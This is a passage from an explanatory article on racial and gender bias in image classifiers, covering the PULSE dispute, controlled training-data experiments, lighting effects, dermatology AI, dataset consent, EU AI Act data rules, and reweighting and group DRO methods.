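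A search through many clusters will also find some that have high error rates only by chance. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of pictures of every kind, and a program examines 1,000 separate clusters of 30 pictures. About 16 of them will contain five or more errors, an apparent error rate of about 17% or more. An auditor should therefore collect new pictures of the same kind and count the errors again before concluding that the classifier does worse on them.

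An automatic search also needs correct labels for the test pictures and a vision-language model that can distinguish the relevant pictures from others. If that model groups dim photos of dark-skinned people with unrelated dark pictures, the classifier's errors on those photos may not stand out.

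## How can one tell whether the data, the camera or the training method is at fault?

One can tell by changing the data, the camera or the training method while keeping the other two fixed, and seeing whether the gap in error rates between groups shrinks. Researchers have done this with training data, lighting and several parts of the training method, and all of these can affect the gap. Changing the training data often has a large effect, but training on equal numbers from each group does not guarantee equal accuracy.

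### The PULSE dispute

The best-known argument about the cause of such errors began in June 2020 over PULSE, a program that turns a pixelated picture of a face into a sharp one. PULSE generates a new face that looks the same as the input once pixelated, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Many different faces meet that condition, so PULSE cannot recover the lost detail. When a Twitter user gave it a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, it produced a white man's face.

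Yann LeCun, then Facebook's AI chief, tweeted that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", according to the online magazine The Gradient. He wrote that PULSE's network had been trained on mainly white faces, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team and had co-written *Gender Shades*, replied that "you can't just reduce harms to dataset bias."

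LeCun replied that he had been talking about this one case. He said bias could come from the data, the features, the model's architecture, the training objective or the way people use the model, but he still held that data was the main cause in modern systems. Engineers used to design a program's features by hand, and those features could suit some faces better than others. A deep network learns its features from pixels, and he saw no reason why choosing one general-purpose network over another would favour any kind of person. PULSE's creators also blamed imbalanced data. After they trained the system on a more diverse collection, its accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79% to 90%, according to *Image Resolution in Black and White*.

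Several researchers objected that the same data can give different results. El Mahdi El Mhamdi pointed to the choice of loss. Suppose a blurred picture fits ten faces equally well, seven with a skin brightness of 70 and three with a brightness of 30. A program that minimises the average squared error produces a brightness of 58, the mean, while one that minimises the average absolute error produces 70, the median. A program that picks one of the faces at random produces a dark face three times in ten. El Mhamdi expected the absolute error to give more Black faces. In this example it gives none, but the example does support his main point that the loss matters.

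Sara Hooker, then at Google, made a more practical argument in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* (Hooker, 2021). To correct a dataset by resampling or reweighting it, developers must know in advance which traits matter and have complete labels for those traits and their proxies. Few photo collections have such labels. Hooker argues that changing the model's design can be less burdensome than collecting all that data. This is a good reason to look for remedies in the method, but a remedy that works does not show what caused the problem. Likewise, if extra data closes a gap, that does not prove that a lack of data caused it.

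The dispute was partly about blame. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophy paper on the dispute, separates who is responsible for a bias from where it enters, and concludes that bias can enter during data collection, algorithm design or model building. An engineer can be responsible for releasing a faulty product even if the fault lies entirely in the data. Experiments can help locate the fault, but they can't determine who is responsible for it.

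### Changing only the training mix

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) ran a well-controlled test of training data in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They trained a network to detect 14 diseases in chest X-rays, using training sets in which women made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the patients. Every set had 48,568 images, and the male and female images included the same number of cases of each disease. They repeated the experiment 20 times with different random splits.

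The measure of performance was the AUC, the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Networks trained on one sex consistently did worse on the other. Even when the minority sex made up 25% of the training set, average performance on it was significantly lower than after balanced training. A network trained equally on both sexes did about as well on women as one trained only on women, and about as well on men as one trained only on men, with no significant loss in performance. The pattern was the same with a second X-ray collection and with two other network designs.

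Because so little else varied, this is strong evidence that the mix can cause a gap, though not that it always will. Alloula and colleagues found that balancing chest X-rays by gender had little effect on two large models. Those models may already have learned from X-rays of both sexes before the stage that Alloula and colleagues varied, whereas Larrazabal and colleagues' networks had started from ImageNet's everyday photographs.

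Klare, Burge and colleagues (2012), in *Face Recognition Performance*, compared trained programs with programs that used no training data. They used 102,942 police mugshots from Pinellas County, Florida, with up to 8,000 people from each group for training and up to 8,000 others for testing. Two of the six programs needed no training because they followed fixed rules, such as describing a face by whether each pixel was darker than its neighbours. The researchers trained another program on different groups. The table shows how often some of the programs matched two photos of the same person, at a threshold that wrongly accepted 0.1% of pairs showing different people.

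| Program | Black people | White people | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel comparison, no training | 65.3% | 70.5% | 5.2 |
| Gabor filters, no training | 61.6% | 63.7% | 2.1 |
| Trained on white people only | 75.4% | 84.5% | 9.1 |
| Trained on equal shares of Black, white and Hispanic people | 78.4% | 83.0% | 4.6 |
| Trained on Black people only | 80.2% | 81.0% | 0.8 |

The training data clearly mattered. Training on equal shares of Black and white people halved the gap that came from training only on white people, but 4.6 points remained. Training only on Black people nearly closed the gap, partly by making the program worse on white people.

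No mix of training data helped much with women. The program matched 73.0% of women and 86.2% of men after balanced training, and only 71.5% of women after training on women alone. Klare and colleagues suspect that make-up is the cause, because photos of the same woman differed from one another more than photos of the same man did.

They conclude that some groups are inherently harder to recognise, since the untrained programs did worse on them too. A safer conclusion is that these groups were harder to recognise in these photographs, for reasons other than the mix of training data. The untrained programs relied on a commercial eye detector to line up each face, and if it placed the eyes less accurately on Black faces, every later step would suffer. The photographs could also be at fault. The sheriff's office used the same three-point lighting for everyone, but a set-up that exposes pale skin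 well may leave dark skin too dark.

In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) compared 89 training mixes that differed only in the shares of the dataset's four racial categories. Each mix had 18 photos of each of 5,000 people. They tested the trained models on whether two photos showed the same person, a task on which guessing is right half the time.

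| Training mix | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of each category | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% | 13.5 |
| 30% African, 23.3% of each other category | 73.0% | 71.8% | 79.3% | 75.2% | 8.2 |

Average accuracy was 74.8% for both mixes, but it varied less between categories with the second. Equal shares left a gap of nine points between the best and worst categories. The advantage of the 30% mix is less certain than it looks, because with 6,000 test pairs per category, each accuracy has a margin of error of about one point, nearly as large as the changes in the table. Another mix, which differed from the second by fewer than 90 of the 5,000 people, had a variance of 12.2.

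A model trained only on Asian faces was right on 71.8% of Asian pairs, while one trained only on African faces was right on 75.0% of them. A shortage of Asian faces in the training data cannot explain that difference. Framing may be one reason, since the Asian and Indian faces filled much more of the picture in the training photos than in the test photos. The choice of added photos also mattered, as adding five more of each person already in the set usually raised accuracy more than adding the same number of photos of new people.

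These findings are evidence against the idea that equal shares of each group are enough, but not against LeCun's view that data is the main cause, because a dataset can have equal shares and still show one group in a narrower range of conditions.

### Too little light on the face

In December 2009, two people calling themselves Desi and Wanda posted a video of an HP webcam that was supposed to follow a user's face. It followed Wanda, who is white, but not Desi, who is Black. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *HP's 'racist' webcam*, HP's Tony Welch said the software measured the contrast between the eyes and the upper cheek and nose, and might struggle without enough light in front of the face.

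This could affect dark skin more. Suppose a pale cheek reflects 40% of the light and the area around the eye 20%, while the same areas of a dark face reflect 10% and 5%. The difference is 20% of the light for the pale face and 5% for the dark one. A program that needs a fixed difference in brightness would require four times as much light to find the dark face. A program that divided one brightness by the other would get 2 for both faces, although the ratio would become unreliable in very dim light.

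The magazine Consumer Reports tested the webcam and found that it needed light in front of the user and that people with more pigment seemed to have to sit closer, according to Consumerist's *Consumer Reports Tests "Racist" HP Webcam* (2009). This supports HP's explanation, but it also means that the webcam worked less well for dark-skinned people. Zunger's reported claim that HP had trained the software only on white faces could also be true, because software tuned on pale faces might need more contrast than a dark face gives in a dim room.

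A similar argument followed the launch of Microsoft's Kinect, a motion-sensing game controller, in November 2010. GameSpot's *Kinect has problems recognizing dark-skinned users?* reported that the face recognition identified one dark-skinned employee inconsistently and never identified another. It identified a third after a single calibration, and lighter-skinned employees on the first try. Microsoft attributed the problem to lighting.

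Consumer Reports tested the Kinect with two players at several light levels. According to The Daily Beast's *Debunked*, the Kinect recognised both players in light typical of a living room at night and neither in dimmer light. The magazine concluded that the problem was low light and "not directly" skin colour. But a test with two people and a few light levels can easily miss a difference. If a light-skinned player needs 5 lux and a dark-skinned player needs 8, tests at 20 and 3 lux will give the same result for both. Low light and skin colour can also contribute together, because how bright a face looks to a camera depends on both.

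More recent studies have measured how brightness affects face recognition. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) examined pictures from controlled settings, such as those for passports and driving licences. When photos of two different people were both too dark or both too bright, the false match rate could be twice as high as for well-exposed pairs, because the photos contained less information to tell the faces apart. An ordinary digital picture has 256 brightness levels per colour. A well-exposed face might use 120 of them and a badly underexposed one only ten, and training cannot restore shading that the camera did not record.

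*Lights, Camera, Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues, 2025) compared similarity scores for pairs of photos of the same woman. It measured the gap between the scores of Caucasian and African American women relative to the spread of the scores. Balancing the median brightness of the two groups' faces reduced the gap by up to 46.8%, and balancing the full range of brightness reduced it by up to 57.6%. Scores improved for both groups. These are the best results from several experiments, and they are for similarity scores rather than error rates. Still, they suggest that exposure can account for a large part of the gap, and that at least two-fifths of it has other causes.

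### Same pictures, different model

Gwilliam and colleagues' experiments also provide some of the best evidence for LeCun's view. They trained models with four different losses on the same faces. After training on Caucasian faces only, all four were 15 to 19 points less accurate on African faces than on Caucasian ones. After training on African faces only, the difference was never much more than three points. The choice of data therefore had a far larger effect on the gap than the choice of loss. But all four models used the same basic network, so the experiments provide little evidence about the effect of architecture. Dooley and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, argue that some architectures make face recognition fairer.

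Compression is a clearer case of a cause outside the data. Developers often shrink a trained network to run on a phone, for example by pruning, which sets the smallest parameters to zero. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020) pruned a network that decides whether the people in CelebA are blond, and found that the pictures on which its answers changed disproportionately showed attributes that were rare in the training set. The training pictures had not changed, so pruning must have caused the new errors, but the make-up of the data influenced whom they affected.

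Training length also matters. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) trained its networks for relatively long because this gave higher accuracy and less bias, which fits Bachoc and colleagues' finding that networks learn the majority first. Hooker also points to differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can influence a model. A group with few examples depends more on each of them, so the limit can reduce accuracy more for that group.

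### How much of a gap more data can remove

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* divides a gap between groups into noise, bias and variance, and offers a way to estimate how much more data would narrow it. More examples of the same kind mainly reduce the variance. "Bias" here means the error that arises when a model is too simple or rigid to fit a group, and reducing it usually requires a more flexible model.

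To separate the parts, a developer trains the model on larger and larger samples and plots each group's error. The points usually follow a curve like Rolf and colleagues' scaling law, but without the term for the whole dataset:

error on group g = α × n^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of examples from the group, α and β are fitted constants, and δ is the floor.

Suppose α = 2 and β = 0.5 for both groups, with a floor of 2% for group A and 5% for group B. With 10,000 pictures of A and 400 of B, the error rates are 4% and 15%. Raising B to 10,000 pictures would lower its error rate to 7%, so more data of the same kind would narrow the gap from 11 percentage points to three.

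The paper applied the method to a model that predicts from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The gap between men's and women's miss rates fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. The fitted curves suggested that about 4 percentage points of that gap, and about 8 points of the gap in false alarms, would remain with unlimited data. The curves for a model that predicts book ratings suggested that more reviews of books by the less represented gender might remove the gap completely.

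Such forecasts are uncertain, because the floor is hard to estimate until the curve has nearly levelled off. Noise and bias are also hard to tell apart when each input has as many values as a picture does. If the curve for dark-skinned faces levels off too high, more of the same pictures will not help, but the cause could still be the light, the labels or the network.

### Testing one cause at a time

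A developer can combine these methods into five tests. All five need a fixed set of test pictures with enough people in each group.

| Test | Result to look for | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ask several people to relabel a random sample from each group without seeing the old labels | Old labels are wrong more often for one group | Labels |
| Retrain on growing numbers of pictures and plot each group's error | The rarer group's error is still falling | Too few examples |
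| Retrain with a different mix, keeping the total and the number of pictures per label the same | The gap shrinks | Training mix |
| Photograph the same people in good, even light and run the old model | The gap shrinks | Light or camera |
| Train other networks on the same pictures, and compare models before and after compression | The gap changes | Training method |

The relabelling should come first, because wrong labels in the test set distort every other result. In the third test, it can help to vary the mix of labels within each group as well as the group's size. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* did this with a classifier for an artery disease. Its training sets ranged from one with the disease balanced between the sexes to one in which every sick patient was a man, where a network could use signs of sex as a shortcut. In the fourth test, repeating the photographs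 with a second camera in the same light would separate the effect of the camera from that of the lighting.

Retraining also changes a network slightly by chance, because training usually starts from random parameters. The developer should therefore train several networks on the old data and several on the new, and compare the two groups of networks.

The tests may find more than one cause, and the causes may overlap. Suppose a detector misses 20% of dark-skinned faces in dim light. Better light alone cuts this to 5%, better training data alone cuts it to 8%, and both together cut it to 4%. Light seems to account for 15 percentage points and data for 12, but fixing both removes only 16, so there is no single correct answer to how much of the 20% is due to the data. LeCun and his critics could both have been right about such a case, since changing either the data or something else would have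 removed most of the errors.

### What Google would need to have kept

Google Photos users saw the "gorilla" error in a finished product, so outsiders could not run any of these tests. To run them now, Google would need several records from June 2015:

- the image classifier and the face detector as they were when Alciné complained, with their thresholds
- the original concert photos and the scores that each label received
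- the training pictures and labels, especially those for "gorilla" and for people
- the training settings, and any steps that compressed the network
- a log of the changes that engineers made after the complaint.

Google has not said whether it still has these. With them, an investigator could first run the old software on the concert photos to check that the error recurs, then photograph Alciné, his friend and many other people with different skin tones at several light levels. If the old classifier confused people with gorillas only in photos of dark-skinned people in dim light, that would support Zunger's emphasis on lighting and contrast. Brightening the concert photos would be a quicker but weaker test, because it cannot restore detail that the camera lost.

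That result would not rule out the former employees' explanation, a shortage of photos of Black people. To test it, the investigator would replace some photos of lighter-skinned people with photos of Black people, some taken in dim light, retrain the classifier several times, and compare the results with those of networks retrained on the original data. Looking through the pictures labelled "gorilla" would show whether any of them were racist insults.

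Google's later improvements do not show whether the data, the camera or the training method was at fault, because more diverse training data was only one of the changes the company reported. If an error goes away after several simultaneous changes, nobody can tell which one removed it.

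## Does collecting more representative data fix the errors?

Collecting more representative data often reduces the errors, sometimes by a lot. The three companies in the Gender Shades audit cut their errors on darker-skinned women by half to nine-tenths or more, but at least one also changed its classifier, so the data may not explain all of the improvement. The evidence is clearer for skin-disease classifiers, where further training on a small, varied set of pictures closed the performance gap between light and dark skin. However, people disagree about what counts as representative, and collecting the data can harm the people in it.

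### What the audited companies did next

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the Gender Shades test in August 2018 on the same photos of politicians. They tested new versions of the three services named in the first audit and added services from two other companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the percentage of people that each service mislabelled.

| | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Everyone, 2018 |
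|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

Microsoft's classifier at first mislabelled about 56 of the roughly 270 darker-skinned women, and later about four. The photos were the same, so most of the earlier errors were avoidable, even if some photos were poorly lit or low in resolution.

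The comparison with Amazon and Kairos suggests that being named in an audit pushes a company to improve. But nobody tested those two companies in 2017, so they may have improved just as fast from a worse starting point. Kairos had also responded publicly to the first audit, so it knew about the problem.

None of the companies has shown how much of its improvement came from data. Microsoft said in 2018 that it had expanded its training and test sets, started collecting new data with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier itself. IBM and Kairos also stressed that training data is important, but the details of their new training sets are unclear.

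The 2018 figures may also overstate the companies' improvement. The companies did not have the benchmark's photos, but Gender Shades described the set fully enough for a company to rebuild it and tune a classifier to it. A test on different photos would show whether the improvement was general. Companies' own figures need even more care. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the benchmark, about a fifth of what the auditors measured, because it counted only answers with a confidence above 99%.

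### Skin cancer on dark skin

Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2021), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, built a test set from photos taken at Stanford's clinics of lesions that had all been diagnosed from tissue samples. For each lesion on dark skin (Fitzpatrick types V and VI), they looked for one on light skin (types I and II) with the same diagnosis, in a patient of the same sex and similar age. The set had 207 photos of dark skin, 48 of them showing cancers, and 208 of light skin, 49 showing cancers. Photo quality did not differ significantly between the two groups.

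They then tested three existing classifiers that label a lesion benign or malignant. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random cancer above a random benign lesion. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Classifier | Its original test set | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

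With so few cancers, each AUC for light or dark skin has a margin of error of almost 0.1, so these gaps are uncertain. The difference in the share of cancers found is clearer. At its usual threshold, DeepDerm found 69% of the cancers on light skin and 23% of those on dark skin. ModelDerm found 41% and 12%, respectively. HAM 10000 classified nearly every image as benign and found only 4% of all cancers.

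The collection later grew to 656 pictures under the name Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI). In *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022), researchers fine-tuned already trained classifiers on DDI, meaning they continued training them on the new pictures. This closed the gap between light and dark skin, which had been 0.09 to 0.15 in the earlier tests. The result is the best evidence here that more varied pictures can correct this kind of error. However, the pictures come from one university's clinics, and *Skin Type Diversity in Skin Lesion Datasets* warns that the collection is too small to produce models that work for all skin types.

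Dermatologists also did worse on dark skin and uncommon diseases. They often label the photos used to train AI, so a developer who collects thousands more photos of dark skin and has dermatologists label them by eye may also add more wrong labels. The labels in DDI avoid this problem because they are based on tissue samples, which cost far more than labeling by eye.

The older collections also lacked uncommon diseases. When Daneshjou and colleagues left uncommon diseases out of the test, all three classifiers improved, and ModelDerm's gap in AUC disappeared. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) finds only a small effect of skin tone in DDI and asks whether the mix of diseases matters more. Even so, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, which pools 18 studies, finds that accuracy tended to be lower on darker skin.

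A collection with the right mix of skin tones can still be unrepresentative in its diseases, cameras or clinics. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes a 2019 competition in which the best program's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy across the diagnoses) fell from 82.0% on familiar pictures to 58.8% on pictures chosen to reflect the variety seen in clinics.

### Whom should the pictures show?

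Suppose a developer can afford 12,000 pictures for a product whose users are 80% group A, 15% group B and 5% group C. The developer could match the users' proportions, collect equal numbers from each group, or collect more pictures where errors are highest. Each option fits a reasonable meaning of "representative", or at least what people want from representative data.

To compare them, suppose the error rate is 2/√n for groups A and C and 4/√n for group B, which is harder to classify, where *n* is the number of pictures of that group. In the third row, the developer keeps moving pictures to the group with the highest error rate until all three rates are equal.

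| Aim | Pictures of A, B and C | Error on A | Error on B | Error on C | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the users | 9,600, 1,800 and 600 | 2.0% | 9.4% | 8.2% | 3.5% |
| Equal numbers | 4,000 of each | 3.2% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| More where errors are highest | 2,000, 8,000 and 2,000 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

A collection that matches the mix of users leaves groups B and C with at least four times A's error rate. Collecting equal numbers of pictures from each group lowers the error rates for B and C and barely raises the average, but B's error rate is still twice that of the others. The third collection gives all three groups the same error rate, but A's is more than double what it is when the collection matches the users. None of the three collections gives the lowest average error rate, 3.2%, which would take about 7,150 pictures of A, 3,720 of B and 1,130 of C.

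The choice depends on how much harm an error does. If a photo app occasionally labels a clock as a hubcap, a low average error rate is a sensible aim. For a cancer test, a high miss rate in one group is hard to justify, even if the average is low. For test sets, equal numbers from each group are usually best, as in an audit.

Collecting more pictures of B, which has the highest error, works only if that error is still falling as pictures are added. If it has levelled off, the extra pictures will be largely wasted, and the classifier will do worse on A and C because it has fewer pictures of them.

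### Consent and surveillance

In 2019 Google tried to improve face recognition on its Android phones by adding more dark-skinned people to its data. The New York Times reported that the contractors Google hired to collect face scans targeted homeless people and students. Google executives called the incident "very disturbing".

Paying people for their pictures is not wrong in itself, and leaving out poor people would make a collection less representative. But someone who badly needs money is in a weak position to refuse, or to insist on knowing what a company will do with the scan. Face scans also carry a lasting risk, because people cannot change their faces as they would a password if the data leaks.

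Collecting pictures from the web is cheaper but usually involves no consent. In June 2018, IBM announced that it was compiling a highly diverse dataset for AI developers (Perala, 2018). IBM's Diversity in Faces collection used openly licensed photos from Flickr. An open license from the photographer does not mean that the person pictured agreed to be in a face recognition dataset. Sony collected pictures with consent and payment for its FHIBE dataset, but the dataset has only about 10,000 of them.

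Critics also object that better recognition of dark-skinned people makes it easier for the authorities to watch them. A person whom a camera correctly identifies at a protest, for example, does not benefit from that accuracy. When Microsoft announced its improvements, Perala noted that the company offered its face recognition to government clients, including US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, as part of a package of tools.

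The usual reply is that a system's inaccuracy does little to protect people from it. Police forces have used face recognition despite its errors, and most of the resulting wrongful arrests in the United States were of Black people. This reply is strong where the police already use a system and intend to keep it, but weaker where a city is still deciding whether to buy one, because closing the accuracy gap removes one of the best-known arguments against the purchase.

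A government or company can also limit who uses a system, however accurate it is. In June 2020, two years after improving their gender classifiers, IBM said it was leaving the face recognition market, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until there was a federal law regulating it. Concerns about who uses a system matter little for a soap dispenser that works for everyone.

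### Can generated pictures replace real ones?

Generating pictures could avoid some of the cost and the problems of consent. One method is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One generates pictures, and the other classifies pictures as real or generated. As training goes on, the first network's pictures become harder for the second to distinguish from real ones.

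Kabir (2026), in *SCGAN-generated skin-tone-balanced extension of the HAM10000 dataset for fairer dermatological AI*, used a GAN to make 10,000 pictures of skin lesions, half on medium skin and half on dark skin. These pictures add to the HAM10000 classifier's original training data, which came mostly from white patients. Kabir compared classifiers trained with and without the new pictures, and offers the pictures for further experiments on fairness. Ira Ktena and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that adding generated pictures made classifiers of tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin photos fairer and more robust, including on data from new sources.

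The main weakness is that a generator cannot supply medical facts missing from its training data. It can show a familiar lesion from a new angle or on darker skin, but some diseases look different on dark skin, where redness, for example, is harder to see. If the generator only darkens the skin around a bright red patch, the picture won't resemble a real patient, and a classifier trained on it may learn the wrong sign.

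The generated pictures' labels are also less certain, because Kabir assigned diagnoses to match the mix in the original collection, whereas each diagnosis in DDI comes from a real patient's tissue. The generated pictures are 128 by 128 pixels, while DeepDerm takes pictures with more than five times as many. The review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* cites evidence that image generators can themselves under-represent dark skin and produce medically unreliable pictures.

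Generated pictures are most useful for varying things that the real pictures already show, such as pose and lighting. A developer should still test the classifier on real people. If the test pictures come from the same generator as the training pictures, the classifier can score well by learning the generator's mistakes.

### Datasheets and model cards

Good records make it easier to notice what a dataset lacks. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on the documents that come with electronic components. In a datasheet, a dataset's makers record why they built it, how they collected and labelled the data, which uses they advise against, who appears in it, and whether those people consented.

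Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues proposed a similar document for trained models, called a model card. It describes what a model is for and gives its error rates for separate groups and conditions. One of their examples was a smile detector, with results broken down by age and sex.

A detailed datasheet for Google's 2015 training set could have shown how many photos of Black people it contained, which Zunger and the former employees left unclear. But companies usually write their own datasheets and can leave out awkward results. A count of people by skin tone would also not show whether most of the dark-skinned people were small and far from the camera. A datasheet is most useful when outsiders can check it against the pictures.

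### The European Union's rules

*Article 10* of the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) legally requires the data for training and testing a high-risk system to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and as error-free and complete as possible for the system's purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups the system will be used on, and reflect the place and conditions of use. Providers must look for likely biases and gaps in the data and take steps to correct them.

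The article does not specify whether "sufficiently representative" means matching the population or collecting equal numbers. Technical standards could clarify this, but most are late. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by the timeline's last update in October 2026.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them, partly because of the missing standards. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include systems that identify people remotely by their faces. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as many medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly. However,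 providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

An ordinary photo app or a soap dispenser would almost certainly not count as high-risk under the Act. However, the Act covers the dispenser's kind of problem in high-risk AI systems, because its data requirements apply to the data used for testing even if a system does not learn from data.

Checking for bias often requires information that data protection law restricts, such as a person's race or health. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) examines this conflict between non-discrimination law and data protection law. Article 10(5) of the original EU AI Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use such data to find and correct bias. The 2026 regulation replaced that paragraph with Article 4a, which already applies.

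artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* extends the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. Google could therefore rely on it to test a photo app for racial bias, if it met the conditions, but the article does not oblige it to run such a test. Europe's data protection authorities had asked lawmakers to keep the permission narrow, The National Law Review reported. The final text allows the use of sensitive data only when strictly necessary, and only when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively.

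The organisation must also restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. These conditions protect the people in the data, but they can make audits harder. An outside auditor may be unable to use the company's race labels, and a company that has deleted them may have to collect new ones to check whether the errors have returned in a later version of its classifier.

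## Can a different training method make up for missing examples?

A different training method can partly make up for missing examples. It can greatly reduce a network's errors on rare groups if the network has learned the right features but relies on a shortcut. Accuracy on the worst group rose from about 64% to about 91% in early results on Waterbirds, the bird pictures with misleading backgrounds. Later work got much of that gain just by tuning ordinary training carefully. The methods help far less when a group is merely rare, and they cannot teach a network a feature that none of its pictures show.

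### Making rare pictures count for more

The simplest methods change how much each group influences the average loss. Resampling changes how often the network trains on pictures from each group. One version, subsampling, discards pictures from the larger groups until every group is the same size as the smallest. The smallest of the four groups in Waterbirds is the 56 pictures of waterbirds on land, so subsampling keeps only 224 of the 4,795 training pictures.

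Reweighting keeps every picture but multiplies its loss by a weight:

weighted loss = average of (weight of the picture's group × loss on the picture)

The usual weight for each picture is 1 divided by its group's share of the training set. A picture of a waterbird on land then has a weight of about 86 and one of a landbird on land about 1.4, so all four groups have the same total weight. Sampling pictures equally often from each group has much the same effect.

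### Training for the worst group

Equal weights do not guarantee equal accuracy, because some groups are harder to learn than others. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead concentrates on whichever group is doing worst. Its objective is to minimise

the largest of (average loss on group 1, average loss on group 2, …)

Each group combines a label with a possible shortcut, such as blond men in CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues developed a way to train large networks for this objective, which repeats four steps:

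1. The software measures the loss on some training pictures.
2. It multiplies each group's weight by e^(step size × loss), which raises the weight most for groups with a high loss.
3. It rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. It adjusts the network's parameters to lower the weighted loss.

Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.2 and 0.8, and the step size is 1. The multipliers are e^0.2 = 1.22 and e^0.8 = 2.23, which give 0.61 and 1.11. Dividing both by their sum gives new weights of about 0.35 and 0.65. If the losses stayed the same, the next update would give 0.23 and 0.77. Once the second group's loss fell below the first's, the weights would start to move back toward each other. Real training uses smaller steps. With a step size of 0.1, the first update would give only 0.485 and 0.515.

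Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method and reported worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 63.7% for ordinary training, 88.0% for reweighting and 91.4% for group DRO. On CelebA the figures were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on Waterbirds and 2 points on CelebA. Group DRO's advantage over reweighting is uncertain because the worst groups contain few test pictures.

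### Why the weights can stop mattering

Both methods can fail if training continues until the network fits every training picture. With standard settings, group DRO and ordinary training had the same worst-group accuracy on CelebA, 41.1%. By then the loss on every training picture was close to zero, and multiplying it by 86 still left it close to zero. The remaining errors were on new pictures, which the training loss does not measure.

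The effect of weights fades gradually during training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, showed this with a network that distinguished cats from dogs, using weights that ranged from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often the network classified images as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the training set, they made no clear difference.

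A likely explanation comes from theory. When a simple linear classifier can separate two classes perfectly, long training moves its boundary towards the position with the widest margin on both sides. That position depends on where the nearest examples lie, not on how much weight each example gets in training. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a more general mathematical account. Subsampling largely avoids the problem because it removes examples, which can move the boundary.

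Regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training pictures, can restore the effect of the weights. One form adds a penalty to the loss:

total loss = loss on the pictures + λ × (sum of the squared parameters)

A larger λ more heavily penalizes the large parameters that a perfect fit tends to require. Sagawa and colleagues raised λ from the usual 0.0001 to 1 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. They also tried early stopping, which ends training before the network fits all the training pictures. The table shows worst-group accuracy on new pictures.

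| Training | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularisation made ordinary training worse for the rare group. A network that cannot fit every picture has to get some wrong, and ordinary training fits the common ones at the expense of the rare ones. Group DRO prevents this. But not every form of regularisation helps. Byrd and Lipton found that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not restore the effect of the weights.

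Even with a strong penalty, a model overfits small groups more than large ones. In Waterbirds, accuracy for the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on new pictures than on training pictures, compared with 1 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant that the developer chooses. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. When C was too large, accuracy rose for the small groups but fell for the large ones.

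### Retraining only the last layer

If a network has learned to recognise both birds and backgrounds, changing how its last layer combines them may be enough. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* describes the method:

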